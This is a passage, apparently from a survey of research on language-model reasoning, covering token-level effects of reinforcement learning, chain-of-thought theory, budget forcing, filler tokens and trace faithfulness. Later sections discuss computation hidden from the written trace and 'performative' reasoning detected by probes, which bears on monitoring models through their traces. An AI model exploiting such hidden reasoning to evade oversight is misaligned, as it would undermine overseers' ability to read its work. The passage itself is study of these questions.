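Much the same happened on a real problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation. These pairs form two families, one of 51 and one of 67. In one of the hybrid's solutions, the text had reached 51 + 67 = 118. The base model's most likely next token was the mark that opens a new heading, and the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap, which found one pair in both families, and the solution gave the correct answer, 117.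 The trained model supplied 84 of the solution's 2,085 tokens. The base model alone failed this problem in all 16 attempts, and the hybrid solved it in 10.

The next table compares the hybrid with simpler interventions on the same 120 problems. The last column gives the share of the 9.32-point gain from training that each recovered.

| Intervention on the base model | Accuracy | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
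| None | 10.00% | 0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Begin with "Alright", then write the base model's first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Write the trained model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 91% |
| Full RL training | 19.32% | 100% |

The trained model supplied about 4% of the hybrid's tokens. The hybrid's solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice as long as the base model's, so each still contained about 250 tokens from the trained model. On MATH-500, the hybrid recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

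The hybrid kept more variety than the trained model. Within 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So it may be possible to keep the choices that improve accuracy without the loss of variety that often accompanies reinforcement learning.

### The opening word

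Every one of the hybrid's 1,920 solutions began with "Alright", because the trained model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model start with "Alright" and then continue on its own raised accuracy by 3.2 points, but making it start with "Alright, I" gave an accuracy of only 11.61%. The base model's accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs, so the 35% is a rough figure.

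A word with no mathematical content can help if it comes before careful reasoning in the training data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests this by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in the mid-training data of Olmo 3 7B. After that change, opening with "Chicken" also led the model into reasoning. In Qwen, some of the gain may again come from recovering from a format that suits the base model badly. At 43% of the openings, the base model's first choice was "Assistant", a leftover of the chat format, and starting with "Alright" prevents that.

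### The choices after the opening

When the opening word was held constant, the trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points. Many of these choices look trivial. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct hybrid solutions to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the 9,099 replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up 2.1%, and numbers 2.2%. Nobody has tested these replacements one by one, so we don't know how many mattered.

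Zhang and colleagues tested whether reflective words could work without the trained model's timing. The trained model often wrote "Wait" where the base model would have opened a heading, so they forced the word wherever the base model started a heading right after a formula. Accuracy fell to 4.48%. Forcing "Re", which begins words like "Re-examining", by a similar rule gave 4.32%, and only making it more probable gave about 8.5%. A heading after a formula often marks an ordinary transition, where an interruption only does harm. These few fixed rules failed, but a rule learned from data might still work.

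A well-timed doubt doesn't guarantee a correction, either. In a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the hybrid assumed that the diagonals lay along the axes. It then correctly questioned this assumption, writing "Wait, is that necessarily the case?", but kept it and got the answer wrong. The trained model also failed this problem in all 16 attempts. Here the models seem to have lacked the ability to carry out the necessary reasoning steps, as well as the ability to choose when to use them.

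The base model carries information about where the important decisions are, but it lacks a good basis for choosing between the options there. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where training had changed the next-token probabilities most. In about 95% of random pairs of one marked and one unmarked position, the base model is less certain at the marked one.

### How sparse the changes are

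Other teams have found similarly sparse changes. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, a stronger one trained with DAPO and a weaker one called SimpleRL. The next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in the DAPO model and more than 98% in SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed them at far more positions.

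They also swapped tokens between the base model's and the DAPO model's solutions on AIME 2024, at positions where the two models' probabilities differed most. Inserting about 280 DAPO tokens into each of the base model's solutions raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Inserting about 173 base tokens into each of the DAPO model's solutions lowered accuracy from 45% to about 8%. The inserted base tokens were mostly sensible in context, so a solution can fail through a series of choices that each look harmless.

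In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models and found that the two models' most likely tokens differed at 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at every such position reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. They take this as proof that these differences cause the gain in accuracy, but the match was guaranteed, because under greedy decoding the replacements reproduce the trained model's solution word for word. A better test used the trained model's token only where the base model was uncertain. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair, came close in another and improved substantially on the base model in the other two.

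Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among paths the base model already knows, but the evidence about single tokens doesn't establish this for whole solutions. As in the earlier ten-step example, the probabilities of the steps multiply, so a solution can be practically absent from the base model even if each of its tokens is plausible. Meng and colleagues also found that about 5% of the DAPO model's first choices at strongly changed positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, and they suggest that these rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter.

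### Planning and execution

Sorting tokens by what they do is another way to find out what training changes. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated planning tokens, which steer a solution ("let's try a different approach"), from execution tokens, which carry it out ("so we add 5 to both sides"). To find planning phrases automatically, they grouped phrases of three to five words by meaning and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. This method is rough because a phrase can be common without steering the solution.

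Most of the models Wang and colleagues trained quickly became more certain of their execution tokens, and then the variety of their planning phrases grew along with accuracy and response length. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the causes of failed attempts. Planning errors fell more than other errors, and in Qwen2.5-7B the other errors didn't fall at all. This suggests that reinforcement learning improves both execution and planning, and that the balance between them depends on what the base model can already do reliably. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports a shift in how often models use different strategies.

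Wang and colleagues tested whether planning tokens matter more by raising the advantage $A of each planning token to $A + 0.2|A|$. Qwen3-4B-Base then reached 31.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 24.9% under ordinary GRPO. The gains were smaller and less consistent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Besides improving the model's judgement about planning, the change encourages planning phrases even when they have no connection with success. In the earlier group with 4 correct solutions out of 16, each correct solution has an advantage of +0.75 and each incorrect one −0.25, as in Olmo 3, so the total for a phrase that appears once in every solution is zero. With the change, a planning phrase's advantages become +0.90 and −0.20, and the total is 4 × 0.90 − 12 × 0.20 = +1.2. The better scores suggest that more planning helps these models, but not that they learned to plan at the right moments.

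Most planning tokens occur where the model is uncertain, but fewer than 10% of uncertain positions hold planning tokens. Much of the model's uncertainty is about how to phrase things.

### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the ability to reason from the choice of when to use it. They changed the base model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, instead of inserting the trained model's tokens. Adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can make a behaviour more likely.

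They first sorted the sentences in a trained model's traces into 5 to 15 types, using patterns in that model's activations. For each type, they trained one vector that pushed the base model towards the trained model's next token. The two models then wrote solutions together:

1. While their first choices agree, the program writes that token.
2. When they disagree, the trained model's activations determine which type of sentence is due.
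3. The program adds the vector for that type to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

This steering recovered about 76% of the gain on average across three mathematics tests for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and it affected 5% to 12% of tokens. It recovered about 11% for five models that had learned from example traces. The clearest comparison uses one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 61% on MATH-500 without guidance. It reached 81.8% when guided by a version trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 95.8% itself. It reached only 66.4% when guided by a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 97.5%.

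Choosing the type of sentence at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in two of the reinforcement learning pairs, and random vectors made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches when to use abilities the base model already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery after distillation might instead reflect a weakness of their vectors. Recovery was closer to half for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning models on the two harder tests, so much of the improvement there could come from using those abilities better, not just from knowing when to use them.

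### Whether borrowed tokens bring borrowed knowledge

All these hybrids run the trained model at every position, so they may use its knowledge as well as its timing. The small share of tokens involved does little to rule this out, because 250 choices between two tokens can carry 250 bits of information, and an AIME answer needs only about 10. Some of the tokens plainly supply content. In one geometry problem, the base model would have written "DA = 0", but the trained model's token changed the value to 6.

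*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that replacing about 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens with those of a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered about 91% of the gap between the two models in pass@8. With the same two models, Venhoff and colleagues' steering recovered about 1% of the gap on MATH-500. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that copied tokens can supply abilities the base model lacks. High recovery from copied tokens therefore can't show that the base model already had all the abilities it needed.

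This objection applies less to steering, since a dozen or so fixed vectors can't hold the details of each problem. But Venhoff and colleagues trained those vectors to predict the trained model's tokens, and the trained model also determines the timing and type of each step. The vectors might therefore contain some information about how to carry out the steps.

The best reply would be to improve the base model without using an RL-trained model, which Akgül and colleagues tried with a method called ReasonMaxxer. They sampled 20 solutions to each of 50 problems from the base model and checked the answers. Then, only at positions where the base model was uncertain, they trained a small add-on to favour the choices made in correct solutions and avoid those made in wrong ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.8% to 50.2% on MATH-500, compared with 49.6% with ordinary GRPO. The training cost about $4 instead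 of $200.

Akgül and colleagues describe this method as doing without reinforcement learning, but it uses the same rewards and advantage formula as GRPO, in a single round. Their results do show that the base model's own attempts contain enough information for a sizeable gain. The claim that the method matches full reinforcement learning is much less well supported. Akgül and colleagues score Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B at 64.6% on MATH-500, while Kou and colleagues measured 91.4% and Venhoff and colleagues 95.8%. The test settings Akgül and colleagues used probably lowered the scores of the models they compared against.

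In zero-RL, whatever the trained model knows beyond the base model must have come from its own attempts and the checker's grading of them. Reinforcement learning therefore produced the knowledge the hybrid borrows, which may include more reliable calculation as well as better timing. Zhang and colleagues' control gives a rough idea of the balance. When the hybrid used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, it scored 14.74%, so 3.7 points of the gain depended on the specific tokens the trained model supplied. They propose a sharper test, for which nobody has yet reported a result. The hybrid would keep only the trained model's reflective words, in the positions where that model put them, and be compared with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

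## Written steps as computation at inference

A base model can answer better when given text from a trained model, even though its weights stay the same, so the improvement must come from computation during inference, before the final answer.

Here, a model learns when training changes its weights, and it computes when it works out a result from its input. Its weights are fixed at inference, so it can compute then but not learn. A pocket calculator also computes without learning. Its circuits contain a method for multiplying, so when someone enters 4,817 and 2,963, it works out the product rather than revealing a stored answer. By these definitions, a model that picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, is computing rather than learning.

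### Why one token allows only so much work

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below produced for this token and earlier ones, but not the output of higher layers. If each step of a calculation needs the previous result, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in one pass. A longer prompt adds tokens to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

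A model can get around this limit by writing a token. The token becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so that pass can build on a result that took all the layers to compute.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove how much the written steps add. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t$ the number of steps. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t)\subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t)\subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2+n^2)$$

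where $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t$ written steps, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in time proportional to $t$. The tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. If $t$ can be any fixed power of $n$, both outer terms cover the same problems, namely those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This class is known as P.

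| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Nothing outside L |
| Proportional to *n* | At least everything a finite-state machine can |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly P |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of logic gates can solve when their depth stays fixed and their size stays reasonable as the input gets longer. L is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in.

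The upper limits assume that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results need three more idealisations. Each attention head, the part of a layer that retrieves information from other positions, must give equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest. Each head must also ignore the current position, and each layer must be able to normalise a chosen part of its input.

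Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume more realistic arithmetic, with a fixed number of digits and rounding after every operation. Without written steps, such a transformer can't even solve the parity task that Tsilivis and colleagues used, once the list of bits is long enough. With $T$ written steps, it can carry out any circuit of $T$ gates, if the dimension of its internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. In the proof, the model looks up a gate's two inputs, computes the output, writes it down and moves on to the next gate. The theorem allows a different network for each input length.

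Both papers prove that suitable weights exist. Neither proves that training would find them.

### Tracking five objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a model must name the first one after a series of swaps. It can write down each arrangement as it goes:

| Swap positions | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
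| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 5 | D A E B C |
| 3 and 4 | D A B E C |

Each line depends only on the line above and one swap, so the work per line is the same after 6 swaps as after 6,000. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, so a finite-state machine can do this task.

To answer in one step, the model would have to combine all the swaps within its layers. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. The first two swaps in the table put B, C and A at the front, but in the opposite order they would put C, A and B there. The model could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. That would take 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps, and doubling the number of swaps would add one round. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve this kind of problem at every length without written steps, assuming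 that fixed-depth circuits can't do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can.

This limit applies to long inputs. A model with dozens of layers might be able to handle thousands of swaps, so the theorem wouldn't explain a failure after five.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on series of rearrangements of five objects, each equivalent to at most four swaps. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing. In another version, they trained models to predict the running arrangement at every position but didn't feed the predictions back in. These models got the same information during training, but only the models that wrote the arrangements down solved the task well.

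### Removing the steps from a trained model

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing a transformer's trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace limits the model's accuracy to at most the best a fixed-depth circuit could achieve on the same task. This holds for any transformer, however it was trained.

The test used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, where a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that had learned to write out the arrangement after each step were always correct on series of up to 128 rearrangements, but fell to chance without these written traces. Some of the models then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. On series of 32, these models scored between 71% and 80% with their traces and between 1.4% and 1.9% without them, so reinforcement learning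 had not moved the calculation into a single pass.

Deeper networks could track more rearrangements in one pass, without writing out steps. Two-layer models tracked about 8, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110.

But training often fails on problems that a network has more than enough depth to solve. When He and colleagues trained models to write only some of the arrangements, accuracy stayed at chance. The models only had to combine two or three rearrangements at a time, which should have been easy for networks that can track 30 in one pass, so the failure probably came from the training.

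The same goes for their test of Qwen3 models, which had to follow an object through a series of rotations described in words. With its full trace, Qwen3-32B named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a trace, no Qwen3 model exceeded 3%. He and colleagues say that their results match the theorems exactly, but the theorems don't predict failure after only four rotations. The models did just as badly without traces on two variants that a fixed-depth circuit can solve.

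Pretrained models also fail at much shorter chains of reasoning when they can't write out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that required following one link in a text and then looking up a birth year. Without written steps, nearly all of them scored within 5 percentage points of chance (33.3%). Only transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. These networks have more than enough layers for two steps, so written steps must do more than make long calculations possible. They also break short ones into pieces that the model has learned to handle.

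For ordinary mathematics, nobody knows the fixed-depth limit, so the evidence is only experimental. He and colleagues replaced the traces of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-32B, then forced an immediate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024. Nineteen checkpoints trained with GRPO showed the same pattern, whether the rewards had been correct or random. Some of the loss may occur because these models rarely have to answer without a trace, and a model trained to answer immediately might keep more of its accuracy.

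They also cut Qwen3-32B's traces short on AIME 2024.

| Share of the trace kept | Accuracy | Answer already in the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model could rarely answer correctly before its trace had reached the answer. If it had computed the answer at the start and did not need the rest of the trace, removing the second half would have lowered its accuracy only slightly.

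### What "already in the weights" can mean

Under greedy decoding, the weights and the question together determine every token, so in a sense inference only reveals what training put into the weights. In the same sense, a calculator already contains the product of any two numbers someone might type into it. This is true of every deterministic program, so it isn't specific to reasoning models.

When a model's written steps are removed, its answers get worse on hard mathematics and object tracking. This counts against the stronger claim that the ability is complete before the model writes anything and the text only displays it. Training leaves a method in the weights, and writing intermediate results is part of that method. The stronger claim is more plausible for questions that a single pass can answer, which may include the 33% of MATH-500 that the largest model solved without a trace.

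### Forcing a model to stop or continue

Experimenters can also shorten or lengthen a model's trace instead of removing it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces from a Google model, then controlled the length of its traces with a method called budget forcing. They stop the model early by inserting the marker that ends the thinking section, or keep it going by blocking that marker and adding "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after "Wait" is added and finds three.

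Budget forcing raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word made little difference. After two forced extensions, the score was 53.3% with "Wait" and 50.0% with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word, a difference of one problem.

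Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that longer traces appear to help in this method almost entirely because cutting traces short lowers accuracy. Wu then added "Wait" to the responses of four other models on AIME 2024.

| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two | Answers unchanged after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
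| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The models often repeated their first response. When they did change their answer, the new one could be worse. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model gave the wrong answer, corrected it after the first "Wait" and went back to the wrong answer after the second.

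Wu's criticism of extending traces is fair. Forcing a "Wait" adds tokens but gives the model no new reason to doubt its answer, just as banning the word doesn't necessarily stop a model from checking. Cutting traces short is the more informative part of the experiment. With the same weights and fewer steps, models solve fewer problems, and they lose the ones that need longer solutions first. The model from *s1* could still get some answers right with only a third of its usual output, which suggests that a good part of a long trace is redundant.

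Muennighoff and colleagues think the ability to reason was present after pretraining and that their 1,000 examples merely activated it. They may well be right about where the method came from, but the model still has to carry it out on each new problem.

### Skipping the thinking section

One result seems to show that models can do without their traces. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, filled in the thinking section of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in advance with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." On two theorem-proving tests, the model did about as well as with normal thinking and used less than a third of the tokens. On the other tests, in mathematics and programming, it did worse with one attempt but caught up when given many.

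However, the model still wrote out its solution step by step after the empty section. Under the definition used here, this text is part of the reasoning trace because it comes before the final answer. The experiment removes the search, the false starts and much of the checking, but keeps the derivation. It suggests that a model can often do without the parts it removes, especially if someone can pick out the correct attempt. This doesn't conflict with He and colleagues' result, since they removed the derivation too.

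In the paper, the model scored 51.3% on AMC23 without the thinking section and 28.9% with it when limited to 700 tokens. The gap arose because a limit that low often cuts off a long trace before it reaches an answer, while a short solution can finish. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with thinking on a single attempt.

Some tests of this kind may also understate how much a model writes. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models often keep reasoning even when the prompt tells them to skip it.

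The benefit of extra reasoning depends on the question. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a benchmark in which it generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but did little for factual recall and could reduce accuracy there. This roughly fits the theory, because recalling a fact requires few steps that depend on one another.

### One model at five levels of effort

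Many current models let users choose how much effort the model spends on a task. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, at all five effort settings. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* combine results from nine evaluations, including tests of programming, science and office work.

| Effort | Index score |
|---|---|
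| Low | 38 |
| Medium | 43 |
| High | 47 |
| Extra high | 50 |
| Maximum | 49 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model's score on an earlier, non-comparable version of the index rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at maximum effort, while its output grew elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens. The score was 65 at extra high effort.

These differences don't measure the effect of longer traces alone. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, developers can choose an effort level even with thinking switched off, so the setting must control more than thinking. Several of the nine evaluations also require the model to use tools, and at higher effort it may take more actions as well as write more. The gpt-oss results better isolate the effect of longer traces, since that model had no tools when its AIME score rose with its reasoning level.

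Scores on other tests also level off at the highest effort settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that going from high to maximum effort raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, from 88.3% to 90.4%. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, it scored 97.5% at both levels. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, that model scored 43.0% at low effort, 55.4% at extra high and 54.7% at maximum. A drop that small could easily be noise, but the last large increase in effort clearly brought very little improvement.

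### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse. In one, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking. As the researchers asked it to think for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. Its traces often mentioned the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

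DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the same task fell from 70% to 30% between the shortest and longest of five responses sampled for each question. This is much weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because R1's responses probably ran longer when it was already having trouble with the question. When the researchers varied the thinking budget instead, R1's accuracy hardly changed.

The same problem affects other comparisons. On logic puzzles, a larger budget helped several of the models that Gema and colleagues tested, yet for most models the longer responses to a given puzzle were less accurate. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled *s1*'s solutions until they fitted a length limit, tighter limits gave higher accuracy, apparently because short traces tend to be those in which the model starts on the right track. Testing whether longer thinking helps therefore requires changing the budget,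 not just comparing long responses with short ones.

Gema and colleagues built their tasks to expose failures, and on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate as they thought for longer. But extra steps did make Opus 4 less accurate on the fruit question.

### Whether training sets the limit

Some limits on longer thinking have little to do with what a model learned. When Muennighoff and colleagues told their model to use up to 512 steps, it ran out of context on 12 of the 30 AIME problems. Other limits seem to come from training. Gema and colleagues found that irrelevant details distracted Claude models, while OpenAI's reasoning models mostly ignored these details but tended to misread trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. The researchers suspect that current training may encourage such habits.

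The most direct evidence comes from models that answer questions about audio. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy was erratic and longer reasoning had no clear benefit. When training also rewarded the reasoning process, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with traces of only 35 to 40 tokens. Training changed whether extra steps helped, but traces this short are weak evidence about models that write tens of thousands of tokens.

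Wu draws a similar contrast in mathematics between forced length limits, which can only limit a model's performance, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces lengthened as its accuracy rose during reinforcement learning. But training was also changing R1-Zero's weights, so the rise in accuracy combines the effect of using each step better with the effect of taking more steps. Testing early and late checkpoints at the same series of length limits would separate these effects.

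*AdaptThink* (2025) reports that thinking has notable benefits only on hard problems, and uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to skip it on easy ones.

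## Whether the written steps mean what they say

Taking away a model's trace can show that the model needs it, but not that the model uses the text the way a reader would. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 68" and "340 + 68 = 408". These steps could relate to the answer in three ways:

- They do the work they describe. The model takes 340 and 68 from the text and adds them.
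- They help for other reasons. The extra tokens might give the model more room to calculate, so that a row of dots would help as much.
- They do nothing. The model would have answered 408 without them. Researchers call such steps decorative.

Experimenters can tell these cases apart by changing the text. If they change 340 to 350 and the model answers 418, it used the number. If it still answers 408, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the line or corrected it. If deleting the steps changes nothing, the model didn't need them. If replacing the steps with unrelated text helps just as much, their meaning doesn't matter.

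*State over Tokens* similarly distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a calculation from one run of the network to the next, from reasoning text, which is what an English reader takes the same tokens to mean. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing everything except numbers and symbols from written solutions made little difference to accuracy. On five-digit multiplication, special tokens that each stood for a whole number worked better than the written digits. In this case accuracy depended on the intermediate results, and neither the words around them nor the usual way of writing numbers was essential.

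### Traces from the wrong maze

It is hard to check whether a long trace in English is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that at each step explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Each line records one operation on one cell, so a program can replay the trace and reject it if any operation breaks the rules, for instance by entering a wall.

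One model learned from 500,000 mazes with correct traces and correct paths. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with the trace of a different maze. The researchers trained one such pair on mazes without loops and another on mazes with randomly placed walls, then trained the models further with GRPO. The table shows results on new mazes of the type each model had trained on.

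| Mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths, before → after GRPO | Valid traces among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes with paths but no traces found only 10.0% of the paths. Swapped traces therefore helped a great deal, but they can't have helped by solving the maze, since they describe a different one.

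On the mazes with random walls, GRPO made correct paths much more common and valid traces rarer. The share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace, which is the product of the two columns, fell from about 46% to 39%, so all of the improvement came from solutions with invalid traces. On loop-free mazes, validity rose slightly, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make valid traces rarer.

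It is less clear why swapped traces help. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than correctness, because accuracy fell when they mixed some swapped traces into the correct ones, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. A model trained on correct traces may also learn to depend on them, so that one error in the trace leads to a wrong path, while a model trained on swapped traces has to find the path from the maze itself. That could explain why the swapped version did better than the correct one, but not why it did better than the version without traces. The extra tokens may have allowed it to do more computation, or it may have learned something general about grids from the traces. Training another version with dots in place of the traces would help separate these explanations.

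The validity test is also very strict. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, so one that fails may still be mostly right. These models had also never learned a human language, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B.

### Filler tokens

Meaningless text can help a model answer correctly, and dots are the extreme case. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter Llama model to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and carries are dropped. For example, 10, 73 and 27 give 00. The model was always right when a row of dots came before the answer, but it failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

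The dots could work like this:

1. At each dot, the network adds a different pair of items.
2. In the next layer, it looks for a third item that cancels the sum.
3. At the answer, it checks whether any dot found one.

The network can do this at all the dots at once. But unlike a written number, a dot doesn't feed a result back into the first layer, so dots can't get around the limit on long serial calculations. The skill was also hard to learn. Ordinary step-by-step solutions weren't enough, and the model needed training examples that split the problem into independent sums.

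Tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 in 2023 found no benefit from filler, but many later models do benefit. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, with or without a count from 1 to 300 before the answer. The count raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%, and repeating the problem five times had the same effect. With written reasoning, the model solved 90.6%, so filler gave about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did.

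In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested 13 models using a count to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on four-digit multiplication, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B did not improve significantly on either. They then tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler, but neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning produced a lasting benefit. It isn't clear which models benefit most. The weakest models Greenblatt tested gained little or nothing, whereas *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller models generally gaining more.

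Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 compute at the filler dots. Neither model had gone through reinforcement learning for written reasoning, so the ability to compute at the dots doesn't depend on it. Some questions asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The researchers applied the model's final output step to its activations in earlier layers, which shows what token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

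To check whether the model used this information, the researchers copied the stored activations at the dots from one question into another. On simpler questions that required recalling one fact, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer became much more likely overall.

Filler text raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared across the model's layers in the same order as when it answered immediately, but were spread over more token positions. With written steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it, so the calculation with filler didn't look like a hidden version of written reasoning.

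### Answers that a probe can find early

A trace may also continue after the answer is settled. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this with probes, small classifiers that used the model's activations up to some point in a trace to predict which of four options it would finally choose. The researchers also cut the trace at that point and made the model answer, and they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text so far indicated an answer. They call the reasoning performative when the probe can predict the final answer well before Gemini can find one in the text.

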